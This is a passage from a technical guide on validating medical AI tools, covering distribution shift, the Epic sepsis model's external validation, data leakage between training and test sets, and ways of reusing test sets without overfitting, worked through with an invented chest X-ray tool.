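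| Taken in bed | 20% | 32% | 0.28 |
| Taken on a new machine model | 0% | 15% | 0.59 |

For two shares p and q, the standardised difference is

|p − q| / √( [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / 2 ).

Medical statisticians often treat values above 0.1 as worth a closer look. A significance test is less suitable because its result mostly reflects sample size. With 50,000 images on each side, even a difference of one percentage point would be statistically significant. The ages in the table match well enough, but the tool is now used on many more bedridden patients and on images from a machine that is new to it.

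Comparing variables one at a time misses unusual combinations and anything nobody recorded. A separate classifier can catch some of these differences. The provider mixes test images with field images, labels each by its origin, trains the classifier to predict that origin, and measures its AUROC on held-out images. A value near 0.5 means the classifier could not distinguish the two sets, and a value of 0.9 means it usually could.

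A high AUROC may reflect a harmless difference. For example, if the newer images have a different hospital logo in the corner, the AUROC will be close to 1 even if the lungs look the same, so somebody has to inspect the images the classifier labelled with the highest confidence. A value near 0.5 is not conclusive either, because a badly built classifier would score 0.5 on any data. The method also cannot detect a change in what doctors count as a collapsed lung, so radiologists should label at least a few hundred field images.

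The provider then records what it found. Article 10(2)(h) requires it to identify data gaps that prevent compliance and work out how to address them. For the new machine, the provider can collect images from that machine model or state in the instructions for use that the system is not intended for it.

### Reweighting the test set

When a condition is merely too rare in the test set, as with the bedridden patients, the provider can correct for it by calculation. This works under covariate shift, where only the mix of inputs changes. The tool's accuracy in the field is then

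A(Q) = average over P of [ w(x) × 1(f(x) = y) ], with w(x) = Q(x)/P(x),

where 1(f(x) = y) equals 1 if the tool is right and 0 if it is wrong. A kind of image that is twice as common in the field as in the test population counts double. From n test images, the provider estimates A(Q) as

Σ w(xᵢ) × 1(f(xᵢ) = yᵢ) / Σ w(xᵢ).

Suppose 200 of the 2,000 X-rays in the first test set are dark. The tool is right about 160 of those (80%) and about 1,730 of the other 1,800 (96.1%). At another hospital, the machines produce dark images 60% of the time. Each dark test image therefore gets a weight of 0.6/0.1 = 6, and each of the others gets 0.4/0.9 = 0.44. The estimated accuracy at that hospital is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 96.1% = 86.4%, compared with 94.5% on the unweighted test set. To estimate sensitivity, the provider applies the same weights to the true cases only.

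Real images differ in more ways than brightness, and nobody can write down Q(x) and P(x) for an X-ray. The classifier from the previous step gives an approximation. If c(x) is its estimated probability that image x comes from the field, then

w(x) = c(x)/(1 − c(x)) × (number of test images / number of field images),

counting the images used to train the classifier. The weights are only as good as those probabilities.

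Reweighting also reduces precision, because a few images account for much of the result. The effective number of images is (Σw)²/Σw², where w is each image's weight. In the example, this is about 530 instead of 2,000. If only 20 of the test images had been dark, it would be about 55.

The method fails if the test set has no dark images, because P(x) is then zero where Q(x) is not. The software may give no warning. It adds up only the images it has, so it would return about 96%, the accuracy on normal images, as the estimate for a hospital where most images are dark. The new machine in the field log raises the same problem.

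The method also fails under concept shift, where the right answer for an image has changed, because new weights cannot correct old labels.

### How the share of cases affects the alarms

Label shift, where a condition becomes rarer but looks the same, has a simpler correction. If π is the share of patients who have the condition, then

share of alarms that are true = sensitivity × π / [ sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π) ].

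With the lung tool's sensitivity of 0.90 and specificity of 0.95, this gives:

| Share of patients who are cases | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 10% | 67% |
| 5% | 49% |
| 2% | 27% |

Collecting cases and non-cases separately saves a lot of labelling, but it can produce a test set in which half the patients have a collapsed lung, a proportion no hospital sees in practice. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* counted 63 case-control studies, which recruit in this way, among 368 American devices with a known study design. Such a test set can give good estimates of sensitivity and specificity, but a positive predictive value of 95% measured on it would be far too high for an outpatient clinic where 2% of patients are cases.

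When cases are rare, small changes in specificity greatly affect the share of alarms that are true. At a prevalence of 2%, raising specificity from 95% to 99% would increase that share from 27% to 65%. The provider therefore needs many non-cases from the clinic itself, especially because the formula assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same from one place to the next.

### The Epic sepsis model

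An American case shows that this assumption can be unsafe. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies hospital record software, released a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on records from the University of Michigan's health system. The data covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019, with a risk score for every 15 minutes. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays (7%). The model's AUROC was 0.63. At a threshold of 6, it raised alarms in 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). Only 183 of the 2,552 sepsis cases were ones that the model flagged and that doctors had not treated with antibiotics in time.

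Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, a member of the research team, attributed the gap between Epic's results and the team's mainly to how each defined sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently, and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to the US government's and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened.

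Removing those scores was surely right, since a warning that arrives after the antibiotics is useless. But it means the drop to 0.63 reflects more than how well the model works at a new hospital. Singh accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong on its own terms. Other outside tests produced AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

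Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. A spokesperson told Becker's (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that Epic had changed the model's definition of sepsis to match the international consensus. Hospitals can now also train the model on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. The new version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version at the same sites. All four health systems had adjusted the new version to local data, so the results don't show how it performs without that step.

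The sites still differed widely. The score at which the model caught 60% of cases was 14 at one site and 37 at another. Differences in prevalence also did not explain the share of alarms that were true, because specificity varied between sites. Among the visits analysed, sepsis was more than twice as common in Michigan (4.1%) as at MetroHealth in Cleveland (1.8%), but only 13% of Michigan's alarms were true, compared with 20% of MetroHealth's. Specificity was 83% in Michigan and 96% at MetroHealth, probably in part because Michigan treats more complicated patients. With Michigan's specificity, only about 6% of MetroHealth's alarms would have been true.

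On Epic's advice, the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet, because the model's early scores are unreliable without one. In Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. Counting them as misses would cut the model's sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%. Counting them that way may be harsh, since an hour leaves little time for any warning, but a hospital buying the model should know that they were left out.

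### Label quality

The definition of a condition can change a model's measured performance even when the patients and the model stay the same. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) compared one set of scores from the second version of Epic's sepsis model against three established definitions of sepsis. Across 198,494 visits, the number of cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832 and the AUROC from 0.85 to 0.94, so neither figure can be interpreted without the definition. The lung tool's claim defines a case as a collapsed lung of any size.

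Even simple labelling errors can make a tool seem much less sensitive than it is. Suppose radiologists wrongly mark 2% of the 1,800 healthy X-rays in the first test set as collapsed lungs. That adds 36 false cases to the 200 real ones. The tool flags about 5% of healthy images, so it will flag about two of the 36. Its measured sensitivity falls to 182/236, or 77%, although it still finds 90% of real collapses. Because non-cases outnumber cases nine to one, it is worth having a second radiologist check every positive label.

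This calculation assumes that the radiologists' errors are independent of the tool's. If the same radiologists labelled the training data, the tool may have learned to repeat their errors, and the test will count those shared errors as correct answers. The people who label the test set should at least not see the tool's output. CT scans would give better labels, but doctors order them for only some patients, so a test set limited to patients with a scan would no longer match the queue.

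### Existing records or new patients

A provider can test a tool retrospectively, on cases from existing records, or prospectively, by setting the rules first and then testing the tool on patients as they arrive. Retrospective data are quicker and cheaper to obtain, but they were collected for another purpose. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, which covers eye-imaging products, found many clinical studies that relied mostly or entirely on existing data sets. Public data sets of this kind have relatively high image quality, and their share of patients with the disease may differ from that in ordinary clinics.

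Most approved products seem to have been tested retrospectively. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, examined all 903 AI devices on the public list of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) up to August 2024. They found a reported clinical performance study for 505 devices (56%) and an explicit statement that there was none for 218. The study design was reported for only 246 of the 505, of which 193 were retrospective, 41 prospective and 12 randomised.

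The tests also tend to be small. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found a median sample of 300 people among devices that reported a sample size. At the lung tool's 10% share of cases, 30 of those 300 people would have a collapsed lung. If the tool found 27 of them, its estimated sensitivity would be 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from 74% to 97%.

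These figures are American, and Windecker and colleagues note that Europe has no dedicated public list of such devices. *Challenges and Recommendations in Regulating AI Medical Devices in the European Union*, a 2026 literature review, does report that developers validate medical AI mostly on data from the same distribution as the training data.

Some evidence links limited testing to worse products. Windecker and colleagues found that 30% of the 43 recalled devices had a reported clinical study, compared with 57% of the rest. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* also links missing information about such studies to a higher risk of recall. However, two thirds of the recalled devices combined software with hardware, compared with a quarter of the others, so faulty hardware may explain part of the difference.

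The best prospective design for the lung tool is probably a silent run, in which the tool processes every new X-ray but nobody sees the result. Dutta and colleagues tested the sepsis model this way. Wong and colleagues could not do so in their 2026 study because the four health systems already relied on the alarms. They acknowledge that an alarm may prompt doctors to order cultures and antibiotics, which make the patient count as a sepsis case in the records. Similarly, radiologists who see a flag on an X-ray may look harder for a collapsed lung.

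If each of the three hospitals sees 200 collapsed lungs a year, a silent run will take eight months to collect 400 cases. A retrospective test on every adult X-ray from a fixed recent period can be nearly as good if the archive is complete.

### Synthetic test data

To avoid the wait, a provider may want to use synthetic images from a generative model or a simulator. Article 10 does not ban them, but they are weak evidence about real patients. Suppose a generative model is trained on 50 bedridden cases and produces 5,000 new ones, and the lung tool finds 72% of them. The usual formula gives an interval from 71% to 73%, which is far too narrow because all the information about bedridden patients still comes from 50 people. The labels are also doubtful, because an image counts as a collapsed lung if somebody requested one from the model, and a radiologist may disagree.

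Some fields have little choice but to use simulated data, since nobody can stage thousands of near-collisions between aircraft. The method in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* checks whether simulated data have the prescribed distribution. It takes the definition of the operating conditions and the simulated data as given, so a data set can pass even if the simulator draws clouds unrealistically. For the lung tool, synthetic images could help find weaknesses in rare situations, with their results kept separate from the provider's declared sensitivity.

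### Real-world testing under Article 60

The provider may also test the tool in live use before it goes on sale. Article 60 governs such tests of high-risk systems outside "regulatory sandboxes", which are test schemes supervised by a public authority. It used to cover only the uses listed in Annex III, but it now also covers products, such as medical devices, that fall under the laws in Section A of Annex I (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 60*). A new Article 60a lets member states permit similar tests for Section B products, such as cars and aircraft (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

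Existing law on testing medical devices still applies alongside Article 60, but it offers limited help because, according to *Challenges and Recommendations in Regulating AI Medical Devices in the European Union*, the EU's medical device regulation does not specify how to conduct studies of AI devices.

Under Article 60, the provider must send a test plan to the national market surveillance authority and get its approval. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law doesn't allow tacit approval. The provider must also register the test. The test may last up to six months, and the provider can extend it by up to six more if it notifies the authority and explains why. The lung tool's eight months would need that extension.

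People must also be able to reverse or disregard the system's output. This is easy for a tool that only sorts a queue, as long as radiologists can return to the original order, but it would be much harder for one that sent patients home. The provider must report serious incidents and is liable under the applicable law for any damage.

It is unclear whether a silent run must meet these requirements. The Act defines real-world testing as temporary testing of a system "for its intended purpose", and a tool is arguably not yet serving its purpose if nobody sees its output. A careful provider would ask the authority before starting.

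Informed consent, which Article 60 requires outside some law enforcement cases, can make the sample unrepresentative. Sedated patients in intensive care cannot give consent themselves, and the lung tool performs worst on them. Suppose all 150 standing patients with a collapsed lung take part but only 25 of the 50 bedridden ones do. The tool would find 144 + 18 = 162 of 175 cases, a sensitivity of 93%, compared with 90% if everyone took part. Participants may also withdraw at any time and have their data deleted, which could prevent an assessor from repeating the test on the same images. The provider should therefore compare the participants with the hospitals' full log of patients and report how many declined, could not consent or withdrew.

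## Splitting the data without leakage

Test data that match the conditions of use can still produce a misleading score if developers do not separate them from the data they use to build the tool. Leakage occurs when information from the test data, or information that would not be available in real use, enters development and inflates the score. It is usually accidental and often starts with how developers split their data.

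### What each kind of split supports

The simplest method is to assign images to the development or test set at random. This works if each patient has only one image. If a patient has four images and 20% of all images go into the test set, then for any test image of that patient, there is a 99% chance (1 − 0.2³) that at least one of the other three is in the development set.

Li and Oluwadare (2026), in *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification*, measured this effect by training four neural networks to distinguish three types of brain tumour, using 3,064 scan images from 233 patients. They did this once with all of a patient's images on the same side of the split and once with the images split at random. Random splitting raised balanced accuracy, here the average of the sensitivities for the three tumour types, by 3.2 to 4.6 percentage points. Yağış and colleagues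 found much larger effects, according to *Eye-Specific Supervision and Fellow-Eye Leakage Audit for Multi-Disease Binocular Fundus Recognition* (2026), with random splitting of brain images inflating accuracy for Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease by 29% to 55%.

Developers can also split by person, site, device or time. For the invented lung tool, each split supports a different claim:

| Split by | Claim the test can support | What it leaves open |
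|---|---|---|
| Image | Performance on new images of largely the same patients | New patients |
| Person | Performance on new patients at the three hospitals | Other hospitals, machines and years |
| Site | Performance at a hospital absent from development | Hospitals unlike that one |
| Device | Performance on a machine model absent from development | Whether the machine or its patients caused a drop |
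| Time | Performance on later patients, once repeat patients are removed | Changes after the test period |

Splitting data by site gives only limited evidence of how a model will perform at other sites. *Patient-Level, Leakage-Aware Deep Learning for Cross-Center Periapical Radiograph Classification* (2026), a study of dental X-rays, tested models in both directions between two centres and describes the result as transfer between those two, not general fitness for use. The lung tool's provider could hold out each of its three hospitals in turn, but that means training three different models. If it then sells a fourth model, trained on data from all three hospitals, it has never tested that model at a new hospital.

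Splitting the data by device is difficult because different machines are used on different patients. If the provider holds out the bedside machine, the test set contains only bedridden patients, who are harder to diagnose whichever machine is used.

Splitting by time matters most when conditions change. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) found that random splits gave an AUROC 0.023 higher on average than splits by time on data sets with real changes over time, and made almost no difference on the others. *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026) notes that a split by time can still put the same patient on both sides of the split. It also notes that dates in public data sets are often shifted to protect patients' identities, so the recorded order may not be the true one.

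The lung tool's provider could train on images from 2021 to 2023 and test on images from 2024, excluding from the test set any patient who has an earlier image. No patient would then appear in both sets, but returning patients are probably sicker than average, so the test set would be a little easier than the hospitals' actual caseload.

### Eight types of leakage

In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) distinguish eight types of leakage. Four come from poor separation of training and test data, one from the model's inputs, and three from a test set that doesn't match the claim.

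The crudest form of leakage is to have **no test set** and score the model on its training data. A program that stored every training X-ray with its diagnosis and looked up the answer would be 100% accurate on those X-rays and useless on any others. This mistake occurs in published research. Princeton University's running list, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, includes a 2001 review of research on family relations in which all 15 papers made it.

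**Preprocessing on all the data** means preparing the training and test sets together. For example, developers may copy rare cases to balance the data before splitting it, which puts copies of the same case in both sets. Milder forms seem to do little harm. Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, compared leaky and clean versions of the same procedure on eight data sets. Rescaling the inputs with averages from all the data changed the AUROC by −0.01 percentage points, and filling gaps with medians from all the data changed it by −0.11. Roth tested 2,047 data sets and also found almost no effect from rescaling. Both studies used tables of numbers, so the results may not carry over to images.

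Selecting features on all the data is more dangerous because it uses the test labels. Suppose a provider has 20 patients, half of them ill, and 10,000 measurements per patient that are all coin flips. About 13 of those measurements will match the diagnosis in at least 17 patients by chance. If the provider keeps those 13 and then splits the patients in half, the measurements will look predictive in the test half too. In Sharma's experiments, selecting features this way added 1.93 points to the AUROC on average.

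**Duplicates** are examples that appear in both the training and test sets, for instance because a hospital stored one X-ray in two archives. Sharma copied 20% of the test cases into the training data, which raised scores by 1.52 points on average. The gain was 2.55 points for random forests, which can memorise individual cases, and 0.65 for logistic regression, a much simpler method.

**Illegitimate features** are inputs that stand in for the answer. Kapoor and Narayanan's example is a model that predicted high blood pressure partly from patients' use of blood pressure drugs. *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning* (Chiavegatto Filho, De Moraes Batista and dos Santos, 2021) criticises the model but acknowledges that its developers had tested it on data from the following year. No split can remove this leak, because the giveaway is in every patient's record. Similarly,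 an X-ray may show a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. A tool that recognises the tube finds patients already being treated.

Hospital billing codes cause the same problem on a large scale. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues predicted deaths in hospital from diagnostic codes alone and reached an AUROC of 0.976 (*Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage of Same-Admission*, 2025). Staff finalise these codes only after a patient leaves, and the strongest predictors included "brain death". The researchers also reviewed 92 published models that used the same family of databases to predict an event during a hospital stay. Of these, 37 (40%) used codes from that same stay, despite a warning in the databases' documentation.

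**Temporal leakage** occurs when a model is trained on data from after the period it is tested on. A bank building a model to predict loan defaults might split its loans from 2020 to 2024 at random. The model could then be tested on defaults from 2022 after learning from a recession in 2023. The order of the images matters less for the lung tool because it diagnoses a present condition, but it still matters for a claim about how the tool will perform on next year's patients.

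**Dependence between training and test samples** includes the patient overlap that Li and Oluwadare measured. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a tissue-slide study that claimed to predict gene mutations in new patients but tested the model on patients from the training data. They do not count such dependence as leakage if the claim is about data with the same dependence, such as a claim about a model meant only for a hospital's existing patients.

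In the last type, **sampling bias**, the test set comes from the wrong population. In one study of autism prediction, researchers left out the borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose. This inflates the score, but calling it leakage stretches the word, because nothing passes from the test data to the model. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that earlier work didn't count it as leakage.

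### When the lung tool has seen the patients before

Suppose the provider runs its conformity test on 400 patients with a collapsed lung, with one image each, and the tool finds 360. Sensitivity is 0.90 and the tool passes. An assessor then compares the patient lists and discovers that 150 of the 400 also appear in the training data, with different images. (All figures are invented.)

| | Cases | Found | Sensitivity |
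|---|---|---|---|
| Patients also in the training data | 150 | 147 | 98.0% |
| New patients | 250 | 213 | 85.2% |
| All | 400 | 360 | 90.0% |

The rule of one image per patient did not prevent leakage, because the provider applied it only within the test set. On new patients, the measured sensitivity of 0.852 is just above the pass mark of 0.85, but the tool fails because the lower bound of the 95% Wilson interval (0.803 to 0.891) is below that mark. To pass, the tool would have had to detect 224 of the 250 positive cases.

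Some future patients at these hospitals will also be people from the training data, but the test set has far too many of them. If they made up 5% of future cases, the expected sensitivity would be 0.05 × 98% + 0.95 × 85.2% = 85.8%, hardly better than the 85.2% for new patients alone.

A better objection is that the 150 patients may be easier to diagnose, perhaps because people with large collapses have more X-rays. Li and Oluwadare tried to separate these explanations. They kept the test images fixed and added training images that came either from the test patients or from different patients with the same type of tumour. Adding images from the test patients raised balanced accuracy by 0.2 to 5.9 points more than adding images from different patients, depending on the network and the test set. Only one of the four differences remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

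The provider could do something similar by retraining the tool without the 150 patients. If the retrained tool still finds about 147 of them, they were simply easier cases, which would explain the gap. But the retrained tool is a different system, so its result can't validate the original. The provider should replace the 150 patients with new ones and test again.

### How common leakage is

Kapoor and Narayanan found 22 papers, across 17 scientific fields, that reported leakage in a total of 294 studies. Princeton University's list, last updated in May 2024, has 41 papers from 30 fields, covering 648 affected studies. These counts don't show how common leakage is, because nobody sampled the studies at random. Kapoor and Narayanan regard their count as a lower bound, since most of the people who reviewed the studies for leakage read only the published text without checking the code.

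Kapoor and Narayanan checked the code in one field, the prediction of civil wars. Of 124 papers they found, 12 predicted civil war, used a separate test set and shared their complete code and data. Four of the 12 contained leakage, and they were the only four that claimed complex machine learning models beat logistic regression. One had filled in missing values using training and test data together, two had wrongly reused a data set with values filled in, and one had used proxies for the outcome as inputs. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the papers. In the fourth, their lead in AUROC fell from 0.14 to 0.01.

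Sharma found that filling in missing values with each column's median does little harm, but the median contains no information about the outcome. More elaborate methods predict a missing value from the other columns, and if the outcome is one of those columns, the filled-in value can reveal it. An assessor therefore needs to know which method the provider used.

### COVID-19 models and merged data sets

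Public data sets add a further risk, because developers may not know what is in them. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, reviewed models that used chest X-rays or CT scans to detect COVID-19 or predict its course. They started with 2,212 papers from January to October 2020, examined 61 in detail, and judged none of the models to be of potential clinical use.

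Leakage was one of the reasons, along with small samples and poor documentation. Of the 61 papers, 16 used a collection of X-rays of children aged one to five as their comparison group. If the COVID-19 patients are adults, a model can score well by telling adults from children.

Roberts and colleagues also describe "Frankenstein datasets", collections assembled from other data sets and redistributed under a new name. The creators of one such collection had not realised that one of its components already contained another. Developers who use these collections can unknowingly train and test on the same images. One paper reported a test on external data, but the "external" collection included both of the data sets used for training.

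Leakage is still a problem. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (Vangala, Guda and colleagues, 2026) examined popular public collections of brain scans. In the most widely used one, 28.8% of the official test images had a near-duplicate in the training set. The researchers could trace about one in eight test images to a patient, and 95.5% of those came from a patient who also appeared in the training set.

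Removing the twins raised balanced accuracy by 0.009 on average across nine networks. This does not show that the collection is sound, because other images of the same patients probably remained on both sides of the split. The images without tumours also came from a different source than most of the others. A simple model given only file properties, such as image dimensions and file size, distinguished tumour from no tumour with a balanced accuracy of 0.959. The best network, given the scans themselves, reached 0.989.

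### Checks and what each can miss

**Duplicate search.** Identical files are easy to find with a hash, a short code computed from a file's contents. AESIA's example of a system for detecting false complaints uses a hash of each complaint's text to keep the data sets separate. But if somebody files the same complaint twice and corrects a typo, the two hashes will differ, and comparing them won't reveal the duplicate.

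Perceptual hashes are more tolerant, giving similar codes to similar images, but they can be far too tolerant for X-rays. Because most chest X-rays look alike, a standard setting flagged 93% of the test images in a collection with no known duplicates. Vangala and colleagues instead shrank each image and measured how closely its pixels correlated with those of every training image. With a threshold of 0.98, this flagged none of the chest X-rays. It may still miss a cropped copy, and it isn't designed to find different images of the same patient. Li and Oluwadare found no exact duplicates in the data where random splitting added three to five points.

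**Identity matching.** Comparing patient numbers finds that overlap, provided each person has only one number. A patient who visits two of the lung tool's hospitals probably has two numbers. Even within one collection, Li and Oluwadare found 42 patient numbers that fell into 18 groups when the letters at the end were ignored. They could not establish whether each group was one person. Hospitals can match names and birth dates themselves and give the provider only a list of overlaps, though this will miss misspelt names.

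If images have no patient IDs, developers can keep each group of near-identical images on the same side of the training-test split, as in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026). Two dissimilar images of one patient can still end up on opposite sides, so the study also repeated its analysis without the test cases that most resembled a training image.

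**Data lineage** is a record of where every image came from and what was done to it, in order. It can reveal merged data sets and preprocessing done before the split. In Vangala and colleagues' study, about 83% of one brain scan collection was also in another that developers treat as separate. The larger collection's documentation lists the smaller one as a source, so anyone who read it could have predicted the overlap. Lineage cannot be traced where nobody kept records, and a provider that starts from somebody else's pretrained model often cannot find out which images it was trained on.

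**Shuffled labels.** The provider reassigns the diagnoses at random and reruns everything from preprocessing to the final score. Since there is nothing left to learn, the AUROC should be close to 0.5. With 400 cases and 3,600 non-cases, its standard error is

√( (400 + 3,600 + 1) / (12 × 400 × 3,600) ) = 0.015,

so a result above about 0.53 is suspicious. This catches feature selection on all the data, which finds chance patterns in random labels just as easily as in real ones. It catches overlapping patients only if all images of a patient get the same random label. If each image gets its own, recognising the patient no longer helps the tool, and the leak disappears during the check. Shuffling also cannot expose a billing code or a chest drain, because it breaks their link with the diagnosis as well.

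The provider can find suspiciously strong single features by testing how well each input predicts the diagnosis on its own, including information the tool should not need, such as file size. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* describes how patient numbers can reveal the diagnosis if developers collect positive and negative cases from separate sources and then number them in sequence.

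A strong feature may be legitimate, so a clinician has to judge whether it would be available and useful at the moment of prediction. The provider should also run the check on the actual test set. In the chest X-ray collection, file properties predicted the diagnosis almost perfectly within the training data (0.992) but no better than chance on the official test set (0.496). The check covers only information recorded as a separate item. A chest drain appears only as a pale line in the image, so the provider needs a radiologist to look through the cases the tool found and note how many already had a drain.

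## How repeated use wears out a test set

Even a test set without any leakage stops being independent once anyone uses its results to improve the tool. Suppose the invented lung tool scores badly, so the developers change a setting, test again on the same X-rays and keep the change because the score went up. Although no test image has entered the training data, the developers have now used the test set to choose the tool, and part of the gain may be luck with these particular patients. Researchers call it test-set overfitting, or adaptive overfitting, when a gain in score comes from choosing versions by their results on one test set and does not carry over to new data.

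Reusing a test set also creates a legal problem. When developers use it to choose between versions, it serves the purpose that Article 3 of the AI Act gives to validation data, and it is hard to see how it could still provide an "independent evaluation".

### The best of 20 versions

Suppose the provider has 20 versions of the lung tool, all with a true sensitivity of 0.90, and tests each on the same 400 cases. Each score has a standard error of √(0.90 × 0.10/400) = 0.015, so some versions will find 354 cases and others 366. The provider keeps the version with the highest score. If the versions' errors are independent and roughly normal, the winning score is too high by an average of

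0.015 × e(k),

where e(k) is the expected value of the largest of k draws from a standard normal distribution. For k = 20, e(k) is 1.87, so the winner scores about 0.928 although it is no better than the others. The Wilson interval doesn't reveal this. For 371 cases out of 400 it runs from 0.898 to 0.949, which only just includes the true value.

Real versions of one tool tend to miss the same patients. If the correlation between their results is ρ, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.75, it is half as large, about 0.014. The excess grows slowly with the number of versions, from 0.038 for a hundred independent versions to 0.049 for a thousand.

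These amounts are small, but the lung tool's margin is also small. A version with a true sensitivity of 0.85 would pass the test less than 3% of the time, but if the provider tries 20 such versions with independent errors, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%.

### When each version depends on the last score

The calculation assumes that all 20 versions existed before anyone saw a score. Developers usually work adaptively, using each result to decide what to try next, and this can make the scores much less reliable than the calculation suggests.

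Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that reusing held-out data can inflate measured accuracy. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random measurements and a label chosen by coin flip. A simulated analyst looked for measurements that correlated with the label in the training data, kept those that also correlated with it in the held-out data, and combined the strongest 500 into a classifier. Its accuracy on the held-out data was over 63%, although no classifier could average more than 50% on new data.

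Inflating a score deliberately is even simpler. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a competitor who submits random answers many times, keeps the submissions that score at least 50%, and takes a majority vote among them. With 1,000 submissions and 4,000 test labels, the vote should score about 61% on those labels and 50% on any others. The inflation grows with √(k/n) for k submissions and n test cases, much faster than in the best-of-20 example. No honest provider would do this, but it illustrates how much information about the test labels a plain score reveals.

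### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues proposed a way to keep using a test set by releasing less information about it. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, stands between the developers and the held-out data. For each version that the developers submit, it takes these steps:

1. It calculates the version's score on the training data and on the held-out data.
2. It compares the difference with a threshold, such as 0.04, plus a little random noise.
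3. If the difference is below the threshold, it returns the training score. The developers learn only that the two scores are close.
4. If the difference is above the threshold, it returns the held-out score with noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

Suppose a version of the lung tool finds 93% of cases in the training data and 91% in the held-out data. The developers get the answer 93%. Another version has memorised its training data and finds 99% of cases there, but only 90% in the held-out data. The developers then get something like 90.5%, and the budget drops by one.

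The method uses ideas from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics that barely depend on any one person's record. If no single patient noticeably affects the answers, developers can't tune a tool to the quirks of the patients in the test set. In the noise experiment, Thresholdout kept the reported accuracy close to the true 50%, within the tolerance of 0.04. When Dwork and colleagues made 20 of the measurements weakly informative, the analyst could still find a good classifier.

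In theory, the number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, provided that few of them reveal overfitting. But the formula in the proof requires about 4.5 million cases even for 20 versions, with a tolerance of 0.05, 95% confidence and a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues used much looser settings in their experiments and say that the values in the proof are not meant for direct use.

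Thresholdout also fits the lung tool poorly. A neural network often scores nearly 100% on its training data, so almost every question would use up some of the budget. Dwork and colleagues allow the first estimate to come from elsewhere, so the provider could use validation data. Even then, an answer that may be off by 0.04 is too imprecise to show that a tool with a sensitivity of 0.90 clears a pass mark of 0.85.

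### The Ladder and pass-or-fail answers

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competitions, where participants mainly want to know whether they have beaten their best result. The organiser chooses a step size, say 0.02. The Ladder compares each new version's error rate with the lowest one published so far. If the new rate is lower by more than 0.02, the Ladder publishes it, rounded to a multiple of 0.02, as the new best. Otherwise it repeats the previous best.

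Suppose the lung tool's best published error is 0.10, or 40 missed cases out of 400. If a new version misses 36, the Ladder publishes 0.10 again, so the developers don't learn that it did slightly better. If a version misses 30, its error is 0.075 and the Ladder publishes 0.08. With steps of this size, the published figure can fall at most about 50 times, however many versions the developers submit, and each repeated figure reveals little about the test set.

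A second variant does not require choosing a step size. It publishes a new error only if the improvement exceeds its estimated standard error, calculated from the case-by-case differences between the two versions. When Blum and Hardt reran 1,785 submissions to a real photo-quality competition with this variant, the rankings hardly changed.

The largest error of the basic Ladder grows only with the cube root of log(k)/n, where k is the number of versions and n the number of cases, but this guarantee is also weak for small test sets. With 400 cases and 20 versions, the bound allows an error of more than 0.4. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports that a weakness in the Ladder leads to severe overfitting on small samples.

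For medical test sets, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, go further and release only one bit per test, pass or fail. Several of them work at the US Food and Drug Administration, which wants to let manufacturers update their software safely. They treat reuse as a multiple-testing problem. When a developer keeps updating an approved product, each result can lead to a different next version, so four updates involve 15 possible tests (1 + 2 + 4 + 8). The standard Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by that number. Feng and colleagues propose less strict corrections that account for how similar the versions are.

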